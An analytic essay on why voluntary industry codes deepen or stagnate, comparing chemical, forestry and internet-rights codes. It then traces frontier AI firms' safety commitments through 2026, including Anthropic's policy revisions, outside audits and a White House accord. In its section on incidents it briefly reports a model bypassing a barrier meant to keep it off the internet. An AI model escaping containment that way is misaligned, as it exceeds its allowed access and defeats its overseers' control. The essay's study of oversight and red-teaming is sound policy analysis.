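The Bhopal disaster led to a code in the United States that did not at first require outside checks. Those checks became compulsory so much later that Bhopal can hardly have been their direct cause. By then, car makers were demanding certified suppliers, and published evidence showed that the association's members were not cutting pollution faster than other firms. These later pressures explain why the code deepened better than Bhopal does.

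A new code can also weaken the pressure that created it. Once Responsible Care had reduced the effect of one firm's accidents on the others, members had less reason to accept further rules. Pressure may therefore fade because the code has reassured the public, even if conduct at the plants has not changed.

An announcement is less likely to satisfy outsiders who return regularly, such as a retailer that places new orders every month or a nuclear inspector who revisits a plant. Chemical distributors accepted on-site audits after manufacturers had repeatedly inspected their premises. The effect depends on what the outsider demands, since a retailer that accepts any certificate will not push for a better one.

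Campaigners often struggle to keep up pressure for so long. Mongabay's *Do environmental advocacy campaigns drive successful forest conservation?* (2018) found no evidence that advocacy alone leads to lasting conservation. Most campaigns seek commitments from companies and governments, and the results in the forest depend on what those companies and governments do next. Cashore told Mongabay that boycotts and market campaigns were one step in a much longer process.

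Having votes inside a code can help campaigners keep up pressure after the publicity ends. In the FSC, environmental groups could propose and vote for the intact-forest rule without waiting for a disaster or a new law, but members could later vote to replace the rule.

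## What the comparison can show about causes

Outside audits, compulsory membership, buyers' demands and campaigners' votes have each come before stricter rules or checks in at least one code, but this does not prove that they caused the changes. The table shows what each code had at the start and what changed later. It separates the Canadian and American versions of Responsible Care, which developed at different speeds, and adds the SFI for comparison. Figures in brackets are approximate years since the code began, counted in Canada from 1984, when signing became compulsory.

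| Code | Present at the start | Deepened later | Changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, Canada (1984) | Compulsory membership, self-assessment | Compulsory outside verification (10) | Penalties, at least until the late 1990s |
| Responsible Care, US (1988) | Compulsory membership, self-assessment | Deadline for adopting every practice (8), ranking of members (12), outside audits and removal of uncertified members (approved 14, begun 16), new safety codes (24) | Freedom of companies to set their own emission goals |
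| FSC (1993) | Outside audits, loss of certificate, votes for campaigners | Duty to maintain high conservation values (5), more prescriptive US rules (15–23), intact-forest rule (23, now being replaced) | Companies' right to choose their own certifier |
| GNI (2008) | Promise of independent assessment, board seats for campaigners | First full assessments (5), compulsory public reporting (7) | Principles and penalties |
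| SFI (1994) | Compulsory membership, no outside audits | Third-party certification and a mixed board (by 8), more prescriptive rules (14–22) | Scope |

### Tests of sufficiency and necessity

A feature is sufficient for deepening if every code that has it goes on to deepen, and necessary if no code deepens without it. One clear counterexample refutes either claim, so comparing a few codes is more useful for refuting such claims than for proving them.

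The American chemical association made its code compulsory for members in 1988, but outside audits began only about 16 years later. Making a code compulsory is therefore not enough to ensure outside audits within ten years. A time limit is needed to test the claim that compulsion is sufficient, because any stagnant code might still deepen later. The claim holds up better for milder forms of supervision, since by the code's eighth year the association had set members a deadline and begun naming laggards to a committee.

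The GNI's record also counts against the idea that independent assessment makes codes stricter. Its founders promised such assessment in 2008, but its principles still cover much the same topics, and its board has not publicly used its strongest penalties. If the GNI's assessments are too secretive to count, the claim becomes that published audits lead to stricter rules. That narrower claim would rest on a single case, because only the FSC among these codes had published audits from early on.

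Neither feature is necessary for a code to deepen. The FSC's rules became stricter even though no association makes forest owners join, and the American chemical association tightened its supervision several times before it required outside audits.

Outside pressure came before every major increase in the table, so it could be necessary. However, industries rarely write codes without it, and it was also present when little changed, as in the GNI after the Snowden disclosures. Outside pressure alone therefore does not explain why some codes deepened and others stagnated. Pressure from repeat customers is a narrower possible explanation. It fits the SFI and the American chemical association, but nothing in the Canadian record suggests that customers prompted the 1994 verification rule.

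The two chemical associations offer the closest comparison. They had similar members and codes, and both made membership compulsory, but the Canadian association required outside verification after ten years and the American one after 16. In Canada, some members of the advisory panel that had read the drafts also pressed for independent checks. This suggests that giving critics a formal role can help a code deepen sooner, but the two associations differ in many other ways. The GNI's demands have also changed little, even though critics hold half the seats on its board.

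### Reasons for caution

With so few codes, some feature will often match the outcome by chance. If a researcher considers five possible causes, each as likely to be present as absent in any code, the chance that at least one matches the pattern of deepening perfectly in three codes is 49 per cent. With five codes it falls to 15 per cent, but the five rows of the table are not independent, since the American chemical code followed the Canadian one and the SFI arose as a rival to the FSC.

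Verification counts as both a possible cause of deepening and a part of it, so codes that start without auditors have more room to improve. One remedy is to count only other changes made after the audits began. By that measure, the FSC, the American chemical association and the GNI all deepened. But the chemical association had also tightened its code before the audits, so its later gains may have happened without them.

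The same pressure may also have produced both a code's early feature and its later deepening. Environmental groups helped design the FSC's audits and later campaigned for the intact-forest rule. If they would have won that rule without the audits, the audits did not cause it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a code whose checks changed for an unrelated reason, as happened when Italy began choosing municipal auditors at random. None of these codes has had such a change.

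Famous codes are also mostly ones that have lasted, and nobody has a full list of those that ended. *Multistakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (2019) notes that no official statistics exist on codes that companies run jointly with other groups. *Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (Marx, Depoorter and Vanhaecht, 2022) reports that estimates of the number of these standards range from 300 to 500.

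Leaving out codes that failed can reverse a result. In a hypothetical set of 100 new codes, half have outside audits and half do not. The audits drive companies away, so only 10 of the 50 audited codes survive, and 8 of those deepen. Of the 50 unaudited codes, 40 survive and 16 of those deepen. Among survivors, audited codes deepened twice as often, 80 per cent against 40. But among all the codes that began, 16 per cent of the audited ones deepened, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

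Results also depend on when the study ends. The American chemical code still had no compulsory outside audits in 2000, after 12 years, but by 2007 a first round was nearly complete. The FSC's intact-forest rule looked like a lasting gain in 2024, but members voted to replace it a year later. Comparing codes at the same age helps a little. The GNI is now older than the American chemical code was when its audits began, so the GNI's youth no longer explains why it has not used its penalties.

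### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

Larger samples reduce the role of luck. MSI Integrity's first survey, *The New Regulators?* (2017), produced with the Duke Human Rights Center, covered 45 multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies share control with campaigners, governments or affected communities. More than 80 per cent began before 2010, and one in five had no power to sanction members.

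MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, drawing on interviews with hundreds of people and more than 1,500 pages of procedures. To qualify, an initiative needed more than one interest group on its main decision-making body, standards for its members, a reach beyond one country, and rules that affect human rights. The list includes the FSC, the SFI and the GNI, but not Responsible Care, which companies and their associations govern.

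They concluded that the "grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect human rights, although the initiatives could still be useful for learning and building trust. Only half of the initiatives that monitored their members published the resulting reports online, and most of the 40 did not require unannounced audits. Eighteen could discipline members, but only 11 of those listed the members they had suspended or expelled. Only 13 per cent gave affected people, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, a place on the governing body.

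The review also offers an explanation for stagnation. Campaigners usually need companies' votes to pass a reform, while opponents can use long procedures to delay it until the campaigners run short of money and staff. This explanation fits the GNI fairly well but fits the FSC less well, because campaigners at the FSC won the intact-forest rule.

The review is weak evidence about deepening because it mostly describes the initiatives at one time. Comparing it with the 2017 survey does not solve this problem. The share of initiatives with a complaints procedure seems to have risen from 40 per cent to 68 per cent, and the share able to punish members to have fallen from about 80 per cent to 45 per cent. Changes this large, in opposite directions and within about three years, more likely reflect different definitions than real reforms. MSI Integrity's *Standard-Setting MSIs* says that the organisation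 dropped five initiatives from its database for consistency with its later research and will not update the database again.

MSI Integrity calls certain design features, including monitoring and a grievance procedure, "necessary, but not sufficient" for an initiative to be effective. It chose these features through research and consultation with members, staff and affected communities, not by comparing codes that improved with codes that did not. Its judgement may be right, but is not an independent test of whether the features are necessary.

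Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of the GNI, replied in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the verdict was premature. Freeman argued that the founders meant these initiatives to be a baseline that law would later reinforce, and that they should now become more open and include more groups from poorer countries. But Freeman admitted flaws, including a widespread belief that the GNI protects online rights in general when it deals only with government demands. The Ethical Trading Initiative, one of the 40, welcomed the review but noted that the label covers very different organisations.

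In MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs*, the organisation's director, Amelia Evans, conceded that "intensive external pressure and more resources" might bring small improvements, but she still thought that bodies which share power with companies could not hold them to account. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, because both think the initiatives can improve. They disagree over whether the improvement could ever be enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which resigned from the GNI in 2016, had already concluded in *Mapping the Landscape of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* that only a handful of the 45 initiatives in the 2017 survey had the design needed to set and enforce standards.

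### Coglianese's review of environmental programmes

*Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, reviews research on three voluntary programmes: ISO 14001, forest certification under the FSC and SFI, and LEED, an American rating system for green buildings. Participation was modest and the environmental effects seemed small. About 7,500 American facilities held ISO 14001 certificates in 2019, while at least 370,000 had enough environmental impact to need a federal air or water permit. LEED-certified projects amounted to about 0.6 per cent of the country's commercial buildings.

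In the best study of ISO 14001, Prakash and Potoski adjusted for differences between companies that volunteer and those that don't. They found that certified facilities spent on average one week less out of compliance with the law. Coglianese calculated that these facilities ranked at most about three percentiles better on toxic emissions. Ten studies found that LEED-certified buildings used energy more efficiently, and eight did not.

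Coglianese warns that the three programmes are not a representative sample. They also cannot show whether outside checks cause deepening, because all three have such checks. All three regularly revise their standards, but regular revision does not guarantee a demanding standard. For example, the 2015 revision of ISO 14001, which dates from 1996, gave senior managers more responsibility and made companies consider the whole life of their products. Companies still choose their own environmental goals, so the standard's scope has grown, as Responsible Care's did, without any required level of performance.

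If a code has several grades rather than a simple pass or fail, a buyer can raise its demands without waiting for a new standard. The agency that manages US federal buildings did this with LEED. In 2003 it began to require the basic certificate for new projects, and it later required gold, two levels higher.

Coglianese also suggests that voluntary programmes may owe much of their success to the threat of law, and cites a water pollution programme that worked mainly because officials were also threatening enforcement. Deepening a code is also difficult because designers who offer companies larger rewards for joining tend to add audits and paperwork to make sure that members deserve them, and the extra burden can reduce participation.

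### Studies that follow standards over time

Marx and colleagues found little research on how voluntary standards change over time or how their governance influences results. Of the 447 measured effects they counted in a database of impact studies, 205 were positive, 31 were negative, and 211 showed no significant difference. This count treats large and small benefits equally, and it does not show whether stricter codes did better.

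The comparison of the FSC and SFI by Judge-Lord and colleagues remains the most careful study of how the rules changed. Van der Ven's broader study of how changes come about, *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (2022), analysed 7,945 public comments from 2012 to 2019 on eight draft standards, for products from farmed trout to jewellery. About 92 per cent of the comments led to no visible change. Businesses wrote two-thirds of the comments that had a named author, but standard setters were no more likely to accept theirs than anyone else's. The content of a comment mattered more, since comments that would weaken a standard succeeded more often than comments that would strengthen it.

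Oxford Law Blogs (2023) reports this pattern in both industry-sponsored codes and codes governed by several groups. In many of the successful comments, commenters asked to remove or relax requirements they considered too expensive or slow. Consultation alone is therefore a poor substitute for pressure, even when campaigners can take part.

This does not contradict the finding that both American forest codes became more prescriptive. Suppose an old standard allows clearcuts of up to 100 acres, a draft proposes 50, and comments persuade the drafters to settle on 70. The comments have weakened the draft, but the new standard is still stricter than the old one. Van der Ven's study leaves out private lobbying before the draft appears, which may matter more than the public comments.

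Stricter rules can drive companies away, as the FSC's intact-forest rule may have done in Russia. *Changing the rules of the game* tested this with a Dutch label for healthier food, using data on 76 firms from 2006 to 2015. Firms whose products had lost the label after a revision then certified less than firms that had lost none, although the researchers had expected them to certify more. The researchers suggest that the firms felt little pressure to return because consumers and campaigners rarely notice when a product fails to meet such a standard.

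### How strong the findings are

The firmest finding is that neither compulsory membership nor independent assessment is enough for a code to deepen in every dimension. This conclusion depends only on the dates for the American chemical code and the GNI being correct. It is almost as clear that a code's rules, checks and penalties can change separately.

There is moderate evidence that repeated demands from buyers help bring in outside checks. The American forest, chemical and chemical distribution codes all fit this pattern, and in each case there is a plausible reason why members would accept an audit. But nobody has compared them with similar codes that faced no such demands. The evidence that critics need a formal role inside a code is weaker, because it rests mainly on the Canadian chemical association and the FSC, and the GNI is evidence against it.

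The FSC and the GNI offer conflicting evidence on whether early outside checks lead to stricter rules later, so the question remains open. The case for expelling members is also tentative. Lenox and Nash found that programmes with a history of expulsions avoided attracting dirtier firms, but they compared only four programmes and studied who joined, not whether the rules later tightened.

Studies of single codes test whether a code changes conduct, which is a separate question. For Responsible Care, King and Lenox found no faster cuts in pollution, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents, and neither Vidovic and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found a clear average effect from certification. Isman and colleagues, however, estimated that the FSC's intact-forest rule slowed the loss of protected forest. This contrast is consistent with a specific limit achieving more than an audit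 of procedures, but the studies cover different industries and kinds of harm.

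## How frontier AI firms' commitments have changed since 2023

The AI firms made their first common promises to the White House, not to a trade association. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### Eight promises without an inspector

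The sixteen companies made eight commitments. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to offer rewards to outsiders who found flaws. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. The other four commitments concerned labels for AI-made images and sound, public reports on models' abilities and limits, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

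The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept the promises, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. The first American version of Responsible Care at least made each member rate its own progress every year.

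The White House later widened the coverage of the commitments. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model it covered. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers separately judged whether documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

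The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The companies averaged 34 per cent on rewards for reporting flaws, which is odd because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

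Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92 per cent. Those whose models don't generate images or sound got most of these points automatically, but the eight whose models do still averaged 84 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

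These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring, so there is no trend to report. An earlier *MIT Technology Review* article, which Wang and colleagues summarise, relied on six companies' own answers and also found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information.

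### From Seoul to company frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Some had signed the White House commitments, but the group also included Samsung, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

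The agreement tightened the demands on companies, at least on paper. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the agreement created no inspector or penalties.

Anthropic had already published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic believes its example encouraged both companies. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month and a fuller version in August.

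Some changes to these documents have loosened commitments, while others have widened them. OpenAI loosened its commitment in April 2025 by adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind widened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Meta said in its first framework that it would stop developing a model if the company could not reduce a critical risk.

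Anthropic lists the changes in each new version of its policy, so outsiders can follow its promises in detail.

### Anthropic's early revisions

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic would temporarily pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

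Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers to meet the third safety level, ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is more specific than a claim that the policy influenced its culture.

Anthropic also broke some of its own rules. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin for a sixfold scale-up of the model (Anthropic, 2026).

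Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect the model. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushing can make tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But when a company writes the rules, finds its own breaches and then relaxes the rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing flaws in the rules or backing away from its commitments.

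The table summarises the main changes up to July 2026.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | More time between tests, and fewer fixed testing methods | Loosened |
| | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tightened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightened |
| | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Loosened |
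| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause now depends on competitors | Loosened |
| | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightened |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause at any time | Mostly reworded |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened |
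| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research, and fewer employees who see full risk reports | Loosened |
| | Public notice of every redaction | Slightly tightened |

Most of the changes that tightened Anthropic's policy affect which dangers the company considers, what it writes down and who reads it, while most of those that loosened the policy affect the specific things the company must do.

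### The promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes that commitment as applying regardless of what other developers did. The company now promises to delay a model in only two situations.

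In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

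Suppose that Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards both expect to build such a model next spring. A firm is most tempted to weaken its own safeguards in a close race with a careless competitor like this one. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise does not apply. The rival cannot make a strong case for safety, so the second does not apply either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but the policy would not require it to.

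The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and better methods together normally multiplied effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

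In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both promises to delay depend on this threshold. For less capable models, Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with equally strong ones, but it makes no comparable promise to delay.

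Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies produced results.

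Some of the safeguards that the most advanced models would need may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

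The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause sets a firm back and a rival may well use the time to catch up. But every other firm can make the same argument. If two firms each promise strong precautions only when the other takes them, they keep their promises whether both are careful or neither is. If at least one of them promised unconditionally, that firm would have to be careful to keep its promise, whatever the other did.

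Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much.

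Anthropic explained the change openly and at length, which many companies would not have done, but the change still clearly loosened the policy's most important demand. Anthropic also made it before the demand became burdensome. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the promise was never tested in the circumstances it was written for.

The new public goals partly replace the old requirements. Anthropic calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments, but it publicly grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company completed one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards. A goal with a date and a comparison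 gives critics more to check than a promise to take security seriously, though Anthropic can still change the goal.

### Outside evaluation and audit

The 2023 commitments mentioned outside red-teaming but did not require anyone to verify that a company kept its promises. By late 2026 the leading firms had accepted the idea of an outside auditor.

As one of two kinds of outside check in its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were safe, so it resembles the audits of management systems in the chemical industry.

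The other check, outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, could be much stronger. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some cases, outside experts must receive a nearly complete version and publish their opinion of its reasoning, its conclusions and the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. The company asks for their comments within 30 days and may not stop them from criticising it, although they must protect confidential information. In the GNI, by contrast, the assessor's report stays private.

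Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that oversees its public mission, must approve them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. These rules deal with some of the conflicts of interest that arise when a company picks its own auditor, but the policy does not specify who pays the reviewers.

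The review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders and the trust decide whether a report meets these conditions. In February 2026 the company said that its models did not yet require one, though it was running trials. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review at any time, which strengthens verification, and the next two revisions kept this power.

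The firms took a further step together on 29 September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it has four parts:

- internal controls that track dangerous abilities, test whether models meet safety requirements and block cyberattacks
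- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent committee of the board to read the auditor's reports and oversee corrections

Accounts differ on how firmly the companies committed themselves. Deutscher describes the four parts as recommendations, several of which the firms already followed. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to outside audits and board review, and quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the accord "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves.

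Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord adds an auditor and makes someone responsible for acting on the findings. But each company appoints its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. Press accounts mention no duty to publish them and no penalty for a company that ignores them. No full round of audits has taken place, so it is also too early to count the accord as a lasting increase in commitments.

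Anthropic has gone beyond the accord by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. An evaluator inside the company could notice a risky decision while there is still time to change it, which someone reading a finished report cannot do. But long contact with employees could make evaluators less independent.

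### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the closest thing the industry has to a trade association for safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and lets members share information about risks.

When the Frontier Model Forum launched, its founders said members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the forum's work. These conditions are much looser than those of a code with detailed rules and compulsory audits. The forum is not known to have expelled a member, and a company that left could keep selling its models. xAI had not joined by the end of 2024.

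The forum's six members were the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the forum improves conduct. Its members were mostly the largest developers, and the White House had written many of its commitments for companies like them. Some of the others hardly develop models, so they could not easily earn the points for protecting model weights. Membership also helped companies earn the point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that was one point out of 30 and explains only about a tenth of the gap.

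Under the new accord, company representatives are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually produce a common code. For now, no AI company has to accept a set of safety rules to stay in an industry body that it needs.

### Duties that are now law

Publishing a safety framework was at first voluntary. Anthropic and GovAI both report that these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for advanced AI. Anthropic adds that governments have begun to require companies covered by such laws to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks.

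SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, whereas the companies had set no penalty for breaking these promises themselves. But the law leaves much of a framework's content to the company and sets no level of risk at which development must stop, so a company that wants to avoid fines might promise less.

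Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, including the promises to delay, the public goals and the outside reviews. Only these commitments, which go beyond its legal duties, are evidence of whether self-regulation has deepened.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can use its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the act.

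Federal pressure has changed direction. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that safety discussions had gained little ground in Washington, and gave this as one reason for weakening its policy. Seven months later the White House obtained the accord. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. That would make outside audits mandatory too.

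### Incidents, critics and customers

The accord followed a serious breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the breach had bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. The timing suggests that such incidents made the firms more willing to accept auditors, but the White House had its own reasons for wanting an agreement.

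Customers have started to ask for evidence too. In 2025 the start-up AIUC worked with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms to develop and release a standard for auditing the safety of AI systems. Buyers could press AI companies by requiring such an audit in their contracts, much as Home Depot pressed timber suppliers. There is little sign yet that buyers generally require one.

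Amodei describes recruitment as another source of pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for researchers, though Amodei has an obvious stake in the claim.

Campaigners have meanwhile turned against Anthropic. In November 2026, on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

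On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work on safety and security. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors showed no clear sign of objecting, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

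The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes pause when no rule requires it to. But it does not restore the old promise, because the company decided when to stop and will decide when to resume.

Amodei also proposed a law that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, and Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027. If Anthropic writes the waiting period into its Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps it there through the next revision, the policy will have a new, specific limit on how fast the company may develop models.

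## Whether the lessons carry over to frontier AI firms

To predict the future of AI firms' promises from the older codes is to argue from precedent. The argument has three premises:

- Some features of the older codes, such as repeated demands from buyers, helped to cause deepening and did not merely come before it.
- Frontier AI firms have some of these features and lack others.
- AI resembles the older industries in the respects that made those features matter.

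If this is true, AI firms' commitments should deepen where the firms have the right features and stagnate otherwise. The evidence about what makes codes deepen or stagnate is moderate at best. The evidence about AI firms is firmer, but the facts are changing quickly. For example, the firms have promised to hire outside auditors, but they do not yet have to accept safety rules to belong to any organization they depend on.

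OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a standards body like the one that supervises American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The brokers' regulator gets its power mainly from a law that requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The new body would lack that power, because an AI firm could leave it and keep selling its models.

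The resemblance between the industries is the most doubtful premise, and it holds better in some respects than in others.

### Shared reputation and small numbers

Chemical companies wrote Responsible Care partly because the public could not tell them apart. AI firms are easier to distinguish because people use their chatbots directly and know the brands. A firm can therefore win customers and recruits with its own good safety record, which weakens the motive for a common code.

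A disaster caused by one careless developer could still ruin the whole industry's standing, yet competition tempts each firm to free ride. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the position of frontier AI firms with that of nuclear companies after Three Mile Island. The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach partly fits this pattern, since five other companies joined OpenAI in signing the White House accord.

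A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. A shared reputation therefore gives AI firms a reason to write a common code, but not necessarily a reason to publish what auditors find.

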